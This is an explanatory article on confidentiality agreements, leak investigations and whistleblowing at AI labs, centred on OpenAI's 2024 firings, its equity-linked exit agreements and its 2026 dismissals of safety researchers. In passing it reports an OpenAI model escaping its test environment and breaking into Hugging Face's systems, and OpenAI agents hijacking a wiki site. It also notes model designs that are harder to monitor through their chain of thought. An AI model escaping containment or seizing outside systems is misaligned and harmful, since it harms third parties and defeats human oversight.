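# Leak investigations and confidentiality agreements at AI labs, and their effect on internal dissent

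## What can an AI lab forbid its employees to say, and to whom?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable AI systems keep much of their work secret, and their employees agree by contract not to disclose it. When internal information reaches a journalist or a competitor, a company may open a leak investigation to find out who passed it on without permission, and may then dismiss the person it holds responsible.

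Those same employees are often the first to notice that a system is dangerous, or that a company is neglecting its own safety rules. To warn anybody, they would often have to reveal information they have promised to keep secret. In the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, a lab can forbid its staff to give almost any non-public information to the press, private organisations or the public. It cannot lawfully stop them from reporting suspected crimes to the authorities. Most of the disputes since 2024 concern dangers that don't involve lawbreaking, and recipients outside both the company and the government, such as independent safety evaluators.

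### What labs keep secret

Labs guard a model's weights more closely than anything else. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. RAND, a US research institute, described them in 2024 as a developer's "crown jewels" because they are the product of its spending on data, algorithms and computing power. Keeping weights secret also protects the public. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove the safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the thief would face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that push developers towards caution. An employee can almost always warn of a danger without handing over weights.

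Training methods and architecture, a model's internal design, are harder to classify. They are classic trade secrets, valuable because competitors lack them, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that thieves have already taken research of this kind from at least two frontier companies. But a design choice can also affect safety. Researchers monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before answering, and some designs leave less to read. An employee who warns that a new design is harder to monitor therefore also reveals a trade secret. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the news site The Information published an article on 1 September 2026 about concerns over how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model.

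Labs also hold findings about dangerous capabilities, such as test results on whether a model can break into computer systems. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. It exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The technical details of such a finding would help attackers, but knowing only that a model has the ability is more useful to regulators and potential victims. The risk of a disclosure therefore depends largely on how much detail the employee gives.

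When a model does something harmful outside a test, the lab can report the incident or keep it quiet. OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and the public learned of it only from independent researchers, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories complained to the leaders of the US Senate that companies had not been fully transparent about loss of control over unreleased models (ARI, 2026). Labs can easily defend delaying disclosure briefly while engineers close a security hole, but a long delay leaves other organisations unable to protect themselves.

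The remaining kind of secret is internal plans and governance disputes, such as launch dates, memos to the board, and quarrels among executives. Publishing these may embarrass a company or help a rival plan, but it doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep them private, because people argue less frankly when they expect to read their words in a newspaper. But these documents can also show whether a lab is keeping its safety promises.

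### The contract tools

Suppose a former employee wants to say publicly that the company cut short the safety tests on its last model. Four kinds of contract terms would each apply to that statement differently.

A confidentiality agreement, often called an NDA, forbids an employee to disclose the employer's non-public information, whether or not it is flattering. An employee who knows about the company's tests only from the inside may not say that they were cut short, or that they ran long and went well. If the company has already published its test schedule, the agreement doesn't forbid a remark about how long the tests ran. The law also limits what these agreements can forbid. OpenAI's revised Raising Concerns Policy (2026) bars current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures, which are reports that an employer can't legally punish an employee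 for making. Whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's earlier agreements were illegally restrictive, and Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) took up their complaint in a letter to the company.

A non-disparagement clause forbids critical statements about a company, even if every fact in them has already been published. It therefore protects the company's reputation but adds no protection for its secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic both dropped these clauses from their standard agreements after public criticism in May 2024, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies.

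In a general release, a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer, often in return for money. The release alone does not forbid the employee to say the sentence. It matters if she had already made the remark at work, lost her job over it and signed the release on leaving. She has then given up the right to sue over the dismissal, so no court will examine whether the stated reason for it was the real one.

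Lab employees receive part of their pay as equity, a share in the company's value that "vests" once they have earned it under the terms of the job. A lab can make keeping that equity depend on signing an agreement or staying silent. Until May 2024, under OpenAI's exit terms, departing employees could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement or later broke it, according to a Vox report that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Sayidali and colleagues put the amount at stake for one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, at nearly $2 million. A company must normally go to court or arbitration to enforce an ordinary promise of silence, but if it can cancel the equity itself, the speaker is the one who has to sue.

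### Dismissal without a reason

Contracts matter most to people who have left or are about to leave. Current employees have a more immediate worry, which is being fired. Employment in nearly every US state is "at will", which means the employer may end it at any time and without explanation, unless a law forbids the reason. Forbidden reasons include discrimination and retaliation for raising a concern that the law protects. A lab can therefore fire an employee over a remark that no contract forbids.

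Anyone who suspects retaliation has to prove a motive that the employer may never have written down. Tomek Korbak was one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026. He said the company told him, orally but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but Forlini notes that it gave no specifics and did not link the firings to METR. Earlier, in January 2026, the company dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove retaliation in her case, though an outsider could not rule it out either.

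Some employees have more bargaining power than the at-will rule suggests. Top AI researchers are scarce, and companies have offered the most sought-after of them packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how this gives them leverage over their employers, and how many of them argue openly about company strategy on social media. Programme managers and contractors have less leverage.

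### Who can receive a concern

OpenAI's January 2026 policy lists most of the people, inside and outside a lab, that an employee might turn to. These people differ a good deal in what they can do.

- A manager can answer the concern, change the work or pass the matter up. In the policy itself, OpenAI (2026) requires managers to escalate issues promptly. The manager may, of course, be the person whose decision is in question.
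- A compliance team can create a record and a route around the manager. At OpenAI this team also runs the anonymous Integrity Line. For a safety concern it checks whether the right people are deciding on the basis of sufficient information, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation.
- The board can overrule or replace executives, and OpenAI's compliance staff may refer a concern to its Safety and Security Committee. Direct contact has its risks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of two researchers fired in April 2024, said he had received an official warning for sharing a security memo with the board, as the blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #8*, relates.
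- Regulators and prosecutors can compel a company to produce documents, and legislators can hold hearings and change the law. California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in autumn 2026. OpenAI's policy allows employees to approach such authorities without telling the company first.
- An outside evaluator can test models, examine an incident with expert eyes and publish the result. It depends on the lab for access: Nolan reports that after the Hugging Face break-in OpenAI admitted METR and another group, Redwood Research, for six days.
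- A journalist can check the claim against other sources, withhold the employee's name and create pressure by publishing. OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct. Its appendix for the European Union acknowledges that the law there may protect going to the press in limited circumstances, for instance when nobody acted on an earlier report or when the danger is imminent.
- The public can press companies and politicians to act. Competitors and hostile governments read the same posts, however, and nobody can take the information back.

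Legal protection is weaker towards the bottom of this list. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, as saying that existing law protects whistleblowers in California when they go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company. He knew of no law that covers disclosure to an outside safety organisation, and thought there probably should not be one. Protection also depends on what is reported, since most US statutes protect reports of law-breaking and many AI dangers are still legal. California passed an AI safety law in 2025 with its own whistleblower provisions, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

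Confidentiality rules are harder to apply to conversations with outside evaluators, because labs invite them in and some employees talk to them as part of the job. Whether a given conversation is allowed depends on internal rules that may be unsettled. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter published after their dismissal, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation.

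### Dissent, leaking and whistleblowing

Internal dissent, meaning employees' disagreement with their employer's decisions, need not reveal anything confidential. For example, some OpenAI researchers openly criticised a pro-AI political group that the company's president, Greg Brockman, was funding, and Curi reports that Brockman dropped plans to give it another $25 million.

Leaking means passing internal information to someone not cleared to have it, whatever the motive. An employee who tells a reporter a product's launch date has leaked without expressing dissent. In everyday use, a whistleblower is someone inside an organisation who reports its wrongdoing or dangers to a person able to act on the report. The legal definition is narrower and covers only some reports to some recipients.

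A single act can be dissent, a leak and whistleblowing. For example, a researcher might want her lab to delay a model because it broke into a simulated hospital network in tests. If she argues for the delay at the launch meeting, she is dissenting and arguably also blowing the whistle, since her colleagues can act on what she tells them. If she loses the argument and emails the test results to an outside evaluator without clearance, hoping the evaluator will raise the alarm, she is doing all three.

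Each side in a dispute over a disclosure can choose the label that suits it. After the autumn 2026 firings, Congressman Greg Casar said that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers, while OpenAI spoke of mishandled information. The researchers deny leaking the Astra story and say they acted within the scope of their jobs. The label matters less than what information was shared, who received it and whether the rules at the time allowed it.

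### Timeline, April 2024 to October 2026

These disputes became public in the spring of 2024. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) and Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) covered the first disputes, and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) covered the latest.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | OpenAI fires two researchers over an alleged leak | Zvi |
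| April 2024 | OpenAI opens its anonymous Integrity Line | OpenAI |
| May 2024 | Vox reports on OpenAI's exit agreements | Bloomberg |
| 23 May 2024 | OpenAI releases most former staff from non-disparagement clauses | Bloomberg |
| 4 June 2024 | Current and former lab employees call for a "right to warn" | Axios |
| 1 August 2024 | Senator Grassley questions OpenAI about its agreements | Grassley |
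| May 2025 | Grassley introduces the AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Sayidali and colleagues |
| Late 2025 | California adopts an AI safety law with whistleblower provisions | Winshell |
| January 2026 | OpenAI dismisses a safety executive who had opposed a launch | Sayidali and colleagues |
| 12 January 2026 | OpenAI publishes its revised Raising Concerns Policy | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Two senators propose similar protections in the annual defence bill | Sayidali and colleagues |
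| July 2026 | OpenAI reveals that its agents broke into Hugging Face | ABC News |
| Late August 2026 | METR publishes its report on the break-in | ABC News |
| 1 September 2026 | The Information reports on concerns about monitoring Astra | Forlini |
| September 2026 | Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigns and attacks its safety practices | Curi |
| 12 September 2026 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promises evaluators employee-like access | Korbak and colleagues |
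| 1 October 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has fired three safety researchers | Forlini |
| 8 October 2026 | The three publish a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies | Forlini |
| 9 October 2026 | OpenAI cites a "breach of trust" and denies punishing safety concerns | ABC News |

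## Why did OpenAI fire two researchers in April 2024?

OpenAI accused both researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, of leaking. Aschenbrenner says the leak was a planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He says the company fired him rather than warning him because he had earlier shown board members a memo about weak security. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his dismissal. Izmailov does not appear to have given a public account.

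### What the first report left open

The Information broke the story, citing one unnamed person familiar with the situation. Its reporters named the two researchers but could not say what they had leaked. According to Silicon UK's summary of the report, the firings followed an internal investigation. OpenAI did not immediately answer questions from the Canadian news site The Logic (Hemmadi, 2024, *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*).

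Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on safety. The Information described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman had regained his board seat only in March 2024, so he could easily be suspected of retaliating.

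Other outlets guessed at the missing details. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* suggested that the leak concerned Q*, an unreleased reasoning project that the press had already covered. Gizmodo later wrote that the two had leaked to journalists. Neither account matches Aschenbrenner's description of the accusation.

### Aschenbrenner's account

He gave that description in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. By then Sutskever and Jan Leike, the superalignment team's heads, had left OpenAI, and the team had dissolved.

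In 2023, Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He shared it with a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, and he says most of them called it helpful. A few weeks later, the company suffered what he calls a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

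The board apparently pressed OpenAI's leaders about security. Aschenbrenner says that within days the leaders made it clear they were very unhappy with him, and human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He says the human resources representative told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. He concedes that he could have been more diplomatic.

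In spring 2024 a lawyer took Aschenbrenner aside for a talk that quickly turned hostile. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, on how much security artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence) would require, and on whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing during the attempt to remove Altman. Aschenbrenner was one of very few employees who had not signed the staff letter demanding that the board resign. He says he thought the board probably should resign, but objected that the letter did not call for an independent board to replace it.

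The company then spoke to some of his colleagues and searched his digital records, and he says it found the leak only at that point. The leak was a document of ideas about the preparedness, safety and security measures that OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. A couple of months after the superalignment team launched, he had spent a day on the document and shared it from his OpenAI email account with three outside researchers. He says that colleagues asked for comments on safety ideas in this way all the time.

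He says he checked the text for anything sensitive before sending it and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. A link to internal slides stayed in, but it did not work for anyone outside the company. When he asked which part was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness.

Aschenbrenner responds that the planning horizon was already public. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) confirms that OpenAI had announced a four-year goal for the superalignment team, which would have run to mid-2027. An outsider could have guessed part of the disputed line from that. But a deadline for a research programme isn't quite a company plan for when AGI will arrive. The words about not setting timelines may also have described an internal shortcoming that OpenAI had not announced. Aschenbrenner only paraphrased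 the line in the interview, so it is hard to judge how much it revealed.

He says the company also made some smaller complaints. It called him unforthcoming because he could not at first remember who had received the document, which was more than six months old. He says it also objected to how he engaged on policy, citing his conversations with outside researchers, including one at a think tank, about his view that AGI would become a government project.

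His most serious claim is that OpenAI told him the security memo was the reason this was "a firing and not a warning." When Patel pressed him, he clarified that the formal warning he had already received over the memo was what counted against him. The accusation of leaking covered only the document he had sent out for comment.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner just before his "cliff", the date on which a new employee's first equity vests. It still offered him equity worth close to a million dollars if he signed an agreement, but he refused. Giving up that much money suggests that he badly wanted to be free to speak, though it doesn't show that he remembers events accurately. Zvi suspects that OpenAI timed the firing to gain leverage over him, but the timing alone can't establish that.

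### What OpenAI says

OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, which summarised the interview when it came out. In July 2024, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told The New York Times, "We appreciate the concerns Leopold raised while at OpenAI ..." She added that "we disagree with many of the claims he has since made about our work".

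In *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, Goldman (2025) reports that Bourgeois's denial also covers the concerns he took to the board, and that she also disagrees with his account of how he left. Her denial therefore directly contradicts his main claim. But she didn't mention the formal warning, the lawyer's questions or the contents of the document, or identify which of his claims are wrong. OpenAI was similarly general about the firings of autumn 2026.

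### Izmailov's side

Much less is publicly known about Izmailov's firing. Bourgeois spoke only about Aschenbrenner, and Aschenbrenner did not mention Izmailov when he told Patel about the firing. Izmailov's speaker biography for a 2025 workshop, *Keynote 6*, lists his work at OpenAI on its o1 reasoning models and on the superalignment team, a later research job at Anthropic, and an upcoming post at New York University, but not his dismissal. Nobody has shown that he shared the same document or that OpenAI accused him of the same leak, so Aschenbrenner's explanation may not apply to him.

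### The 2023 breach and the memo

The same New York Times article, which The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), revealed that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds and stores its models.

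OpenAI executives told staff about the hack at a meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The Times based this account on two anonymous sources. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) adds that the executives informed the board.

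The Times reported that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after this breach, and Fortune (2024) wrote that the breach led him to send it. The dates make Fortune's account doubtful. Aschenbrenner says he wrote the memo a few weeks before the incident that prompted him to send it. But Goldman reports that he joined OpenAI's superalignment team when it was new, and OpenAI launched that team three months after telling staff about the forum breach. Unless he already worked there in another role, he could not have written an internal memo before the breach. He may have meant a different incident. The published transcript of the interview now carries a correction at this point, which says that an item once linked there was not the incident he was referring to but doesn't identify the right one.

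Whichever incident he meant, the forum breach gives his memo some support, because it showed that an outsider could take technical secrets from OpenAI, which was part of what he feared. But it did not show that a foreign state could take the weights, and OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, told the Times that the company had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT. If the board already knew about the breach, as Jackson reports, the memo would have been useful to it for the argument that OpenAI's defences were still too weak.

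### What the two sides agree on

OpenAI and Aschenbrenner agree that the company fired him, that it gave leaking as the reason, and that he had raised security concerns internally. He also admits sending outsiders the internal document behind the accusation. They disagree about whether raising those concerns contributed to the firing.

Most of the details that make the case look like retaliation come only from Aschenbrenner. These include the HR warning and the remark about racism, the questions about loyalty, and the explanation he says he heard when OpenAI fired him. So do some details that make the leak look trivial, such as what he removed from the document and which line OpenAI objected to. He says he has since described the events to a few dozen former colleagues and that they all thought the firing was insane, but they were reacting to his version.

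### A real breach, or punishment for going to the board?

Some evidence fits the explanation that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner for a genuine breach of confidentiality. He admitted sharing the document, and he had to edit it first, which shows that the original contained something sensitive. Izmailov's case also fits, because OpenAI accused him of leaking too and nobody has suggested that he complained to the board. Aschenbrenner also says that OpenAI had promoted him only a few months before it fired him, which would be odd if its leaders had been waiting for an excuse. But Sutskever backed that promotion, and he may not have shared the other leaders' irritation.

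Some former colleagues doubted Aschenbrenner's discretion. Several researchers told Goldman that at a holiday party Aschenbrenner had told Alexandr Wang, then the head of another AI company, how many AI chips OpenAI owned. Two people said they had overheard it. Aschenbrenner and Wang deny that the exchange took place, and Goldman reports that it had nothing to do with the firing.

According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI questioned him about his opinions and loyalty before it found the document, which makes it harder to explain his firing as a simple breach. If so, something else must have started the investigation, possibly an unrelated leak, in which case searching the files of people who had access would be ordinary practice. Zvi thinks OpenAI was looking for a reason to dismiss him, but cautions that this is only one side of the story.

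OpenAI may instead have fired Aschenbrenner for going to the board. If its representatives really told him that he was fired rather than warned because of the memo, they came close to admitting this. Such a firing would be troubling, because a board is meant to oversee executives and can't do so if employees get into trouble for informing it. Patel suggested to him that OpenAI would probably defend the firing by saying he had gone outside the chain of command. HR might also have objected to something in the memo. The Times article notes that federal and California law don't allow OpenAI to keep people from working there because of their nationality, so a proposal to treat Chinese colleagues differently would have given HR a reason to step in. Aschenbrenner has not said that he proposed this.

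His own account suggests a mixture of the two. Employers often punish a second offence more severely than a first, and by his telling OpenAI treated the board memo as the first offence and the shared document as the second. If so, the document was a real, though perhaps minor, ground for discipline, and the earlier memo was the reason he was fired rather than punished less severely. This is the most plausible reading of the public evidence, but it depends heavily on his report of a conversation that OpenAI disputes.

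OpenAI's own records could settle much of this. The written warning would show whether HR objected to the memo's contents, its tone or its recipients. Notes from the dismissal meeting would confirm or refute the remark about the memo. Comparing the document the three researchers received with the company's 2023 sharing rules would show whether Aschenbrenner disclosed anything confidential. Records of how OpenAI treated other employees who sent safety drafts to outsiders would also help. If it punished only Aschenbrenner, who had written to the board, its denial would be hard to believe. The investigation file should record what prompted the inquiry and when, and it might also explain why OpenAI fired Izmailov.

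## How did OpenAI's exit agreements keep former employees quiet?

OpenAI offered Leopold Aschenbrenner unvested equity if he signed an agreement when he left. Until May 2024, it told employees who had stayed longer that they would lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a general release that included a permanent promise not to disparage the company. They also had to keep the terms secret. Most of them signed. OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and within a week of Vox first reporting the practice, it released most former employees from the non-disparagement promise.

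### How OpenAI tied equity to a signature

In 2024 OpenAI employees often received most of their expected pay as equity, in the form of "units" in a holding company. Because OpenAI was a private company, they could not sell these units on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets current and former staff sell units to buyers it approves. One such sale valued OpenAI at $86 billion in February 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

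The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the governing contract of OpenAI's holding company, set the condition on the equity. Anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims. If they did not, the company would cancel all their units, including vested ones, and backdate the cancellation to the day they left. They would also have to return any payments received on those units after leaving.

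A new employee who read the contract closely would probably not have been alarmed, because it described an ordinary release, which covers only claims about things that have already happened. But the contract also required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", and employees saw OpenAI's version only when they left.

Departing employees received a letter and a release. In one such letter, OpenAI (2024) told a resigning employee that she had to sign the release within 60 days to keep her vested units. In the release, OpenAI offered her only those same units in return.

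Four executives put their names to these papers.

| Document | Signed for OpenAI by | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Holding company contract, 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive | Cancelled the units of anyone who did not sign a release within 60 days, and let the company choose who could sell |
| Exit letter, 2024 | Diane Yoon, vice-president of people, and Jason Kwon, general counsel | Told the employee about the 60-day condition |
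| General release, 2024 | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Set out the promises the employee had to make |

Altman signed the holding company contract three times, once for the company that managed it and twice on behalf of its members under a power of attorney. Kwon had become chief strategy officer by the time the documents leaked.

### What employees promised

The non-disparagement clause barred former employees from making disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party about OpenAI, its executives or its investors in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". It had no exception for true statements or for facts the press had already reported. A former employee could argue that a sober safety warning is meant to protect the public rather than harm anyone's reputation, but she would be making that argument to an arbitrator after OpenAI had accused her of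 breaking the agreement.

A separate clause required a departing employee to keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but she was liable if any of them talked. Vox reporter Piper (2024) wrote in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. The wording is slightly narrower, since it protects the "terms", so merely admitting that she had signed something might have been allowed. But if she explained that she was not free to criticise OpenAI, she would have revealed a term. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee was quiet because she was content or because she had agreed not to criticise the company.

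The release also restated her duty of confidentiality in very broad terms. Besides trade secrets, the duty covered OpenAI's policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies", and she could not disclose any of this without written consent from the chief operating officer. An account of how the company decides that a model is safe to launch would fall into several of these categories.

She gave up her legal claims too, explicitly including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing.

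OpenAI's exit agreements had some exceptions. Former employees could still give information to government agencies and file charges with them, although they waived any money they might win as a result. They could obey a court order if they promptly notified human resources. They could also disclose sexual harassment, and they kept the rights that US labour law does not let employees sign away. No exception covered disclosures to journalists, outside evaluators or the public, so a former employee with a safety concern that involved no lawbreaking had almost nobody she could safely tell. Whistleblowers later complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements.

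If OpenAI proved a breach, it could claim damages, an injunction and the former employee's equity. A private arbitrator in San Francisco would decide the case. The two sides would split the arbitrator's costs, and the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees.

### Seven days, and the power to block sales

Although the limit was 60 days, the release lapsed if the employee did not sign it within seven days. She then depended on OpenAI to issue another one before the 60 days ran out. The release also required her to declare that she was signing voluntarily and that she had either used a lawyer or chosen not to.

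Vox reviewed emails in which employees asked for more time to get legal advice. One asked for an extra week, and a company representative replied that the release had to be signed within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, the representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and said OpenAI was only following the rules. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

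After one former employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent him new documents. It no longer said it might cancel his units, but warned that he would be "not eligible" for future tender offers unless he signed. Tender offers were the normal way to sell units, so he would have kept his units but been unable to sell them.

The OpenAI contract supported this second threat. The managing company could set the price and number of units for sale in a tender offer and choose who took part. It could also buy out a former employee at any time for cash at fair market value. That is much milder than cancellation, but she would lose any later growth in the units' value.

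The contract also let the company cancel vested units when it removed a member on certain grounds, such as "cause" or a good-faith judgement that keeping the member would be materially adverse to the company. This is somewhat narrower than Vox's description, which applied the power to any employee OpenAI dismissed. The company could still decide in good faith that a prominent critic was bad for its interests. Former employees told Vox they worried that OpenAI could give up one of these powers and use another.

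### What one employee would gain or lose

Suppose an engineer leaves OpenAI in March 2024 with vested units worth $2 million, and that their price stays the same.

If a departing employee with $2 million in units signs the exit agreement within the week, she keeps them but can't criticise the company for the rest of her life. OpenAI pays her nothing extra. At the next tender offer, it lets her sell a quarter of her units, which leaves her with $500,000 in cash and $1.5 million in units.

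If a departing employee with $2 million in units refuses to sign the exit agreement, her units become worthless after 60 days. She can still criticise OpenAI, but she cannot reveal its confidential information because she also signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined. If OpenAI instead uses its milder threat and stops her from selling her units, she still has $2 million on paper but cannot spend it.

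Suppose she signs, sells the quarter, and a year later publishes an essay arguing, entirely from public sources, that OpenAI neglects safety. OpenAI takes her to arbitration and wins. It recovers the $1.5 million in units and argues that she also owes it the $500,000 from the sale. If its legal fees come to $300,000, she could lose $2.3 million, plus damages and the cost of her own lawyer.

Signing the agreement and then criticising OpenAI was therefore the most expensive choice. An employee who thought she might want to criticise the company later had to decide within days of leaving whether that freedom was worth $2 million, probably before she knew what she would want to say.

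### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo decided in April 2024 not to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He had joined the company in 2022 to work on governance, and he resigned because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He understood from the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused. He and his wife thought hard about it and decided his freedom to speak mattered more. He told OpenAI he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

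Kokotajlo estimated that the equity, which TIME put at about $2 million, made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. At the time, he was unsure whether the sacrifice was worthwhile and did not yet know what he wanted to say about OpenAI.

By refusing to sign, he avoided new obligations, but he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement from when he was hired. He could say that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders but could not reveal internal information to explain why. Unlike those who signed the exit agreement, he could also tell the public what he had given up and why.

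### How the story broke

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI on 14 May 2024. Leike's first public explanation was "I resigned". Observers wondered why former employees were saying so little. Piper, who had seen the exit agreement, answered them on 17 May by reporting its terms and Kokotajlo's refusal to sign it.

OpenAI replied after publication that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. When Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, as her sources understood it to be, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

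OpenAI's denial and Kokotajlo's account can both be true. If the 60 days began when he resigned in April, they ended in the last days of May at the earliest. OpenAI had threatened to cancel his equity, but the deadline had not arrived when it promised not to cancel it.

Altman apologised on 18 May. He confirmed that the exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity, and said it should never have been there. He wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. He said OpenAI had been fixing the paperwork for about a month, and invited former employees who were worried about an old agreement to contact him.

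Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that he was to blame for how long it had lasted. If so, the team noticed it around the time of Kokotajlo's refusal, which may have prompted the discovery.

### What Altman and his executives knew

On 22 May Vox published the documents, which made these explanations harder to accept. Altman had signed the contract that let OpenAI cancel vested units. Kwon's name was on an exit letter that stated the 60-day condition in one plain sentence. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the contract without Altman's knowledge, and the company did not answer directly. Kwon apologised for the distress it had caused.

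Altman approved the power to cancel equity when he signed the contract, but he may not have read the clause, which sits deep in a long legal document, or known what human resources was telling people who resigned. A chief executive could sign such a contract on his lawyers' advice and truthfully say he was unaware of the threats. Kwon is in a weaker position because the exit letter is short, its condition is easy to understand, and a general counsel's job includes knowing what such a letter commits the company to.

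Bloomberg reported, citing an unnamed source, that Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting the same day. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, stated in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the practice and how involved he was in it. Fortune (2025) reported the declaration, which accompanied a court brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Markov's account calls for some caution because he had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he had been in a position to hear what Altman told staff.

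Nobody has publicly identified who decided to put a non-disparagement clause in a release of claims, or who authorised the threat to exclude a former employee from tender offers. Emails between the legal team, human resources and Altman would show whether he knew about either decision.

### What OpenAI's memo released people from

On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. That promise covered Kokotajlo, who had accepted that he would lose his equity. The company also said it would not enforce terms that barred former employees from disparaging it or recruiting its staff. In a public statement, it said it was releasing people from their non-disparagement obligations and removing the clause from its standard exit papers.

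OpenAI did not release former employees from non-disparagement promises that were mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage them. Bloomberg accordingly reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees. The company did not say whom the exception covered. Senior people with their own lawyers were most likely to have negotiated a mutual promise, so the exception may have kept some of the best-informed former employees quiet.

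The release also left several of OpenAI's other powers in place. Former employees still owed OpenAI confidentiality, and OpenAI did not offer in its statement to restore the legal claims they had signed away. Vox pointed out that OpenAI had also not promised to let everyone sell their units, including people who had refused to sign or had criticised the company. A spokesperson responded that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", which addresses people who join a competitor but not those who refuse to sign or who criticise OpenAI.

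*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post, listed former OpenAI staff in influential policy and evaluation jobs who might still be bound by a non-disparagement agreement. Several responded publicly. Chris Painter, head of policy at METR, and Geoffrey Irving, research director at the UK AI Safety Institute, said they had not signed the agreement. Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, said OpenAI had recently released her from it.

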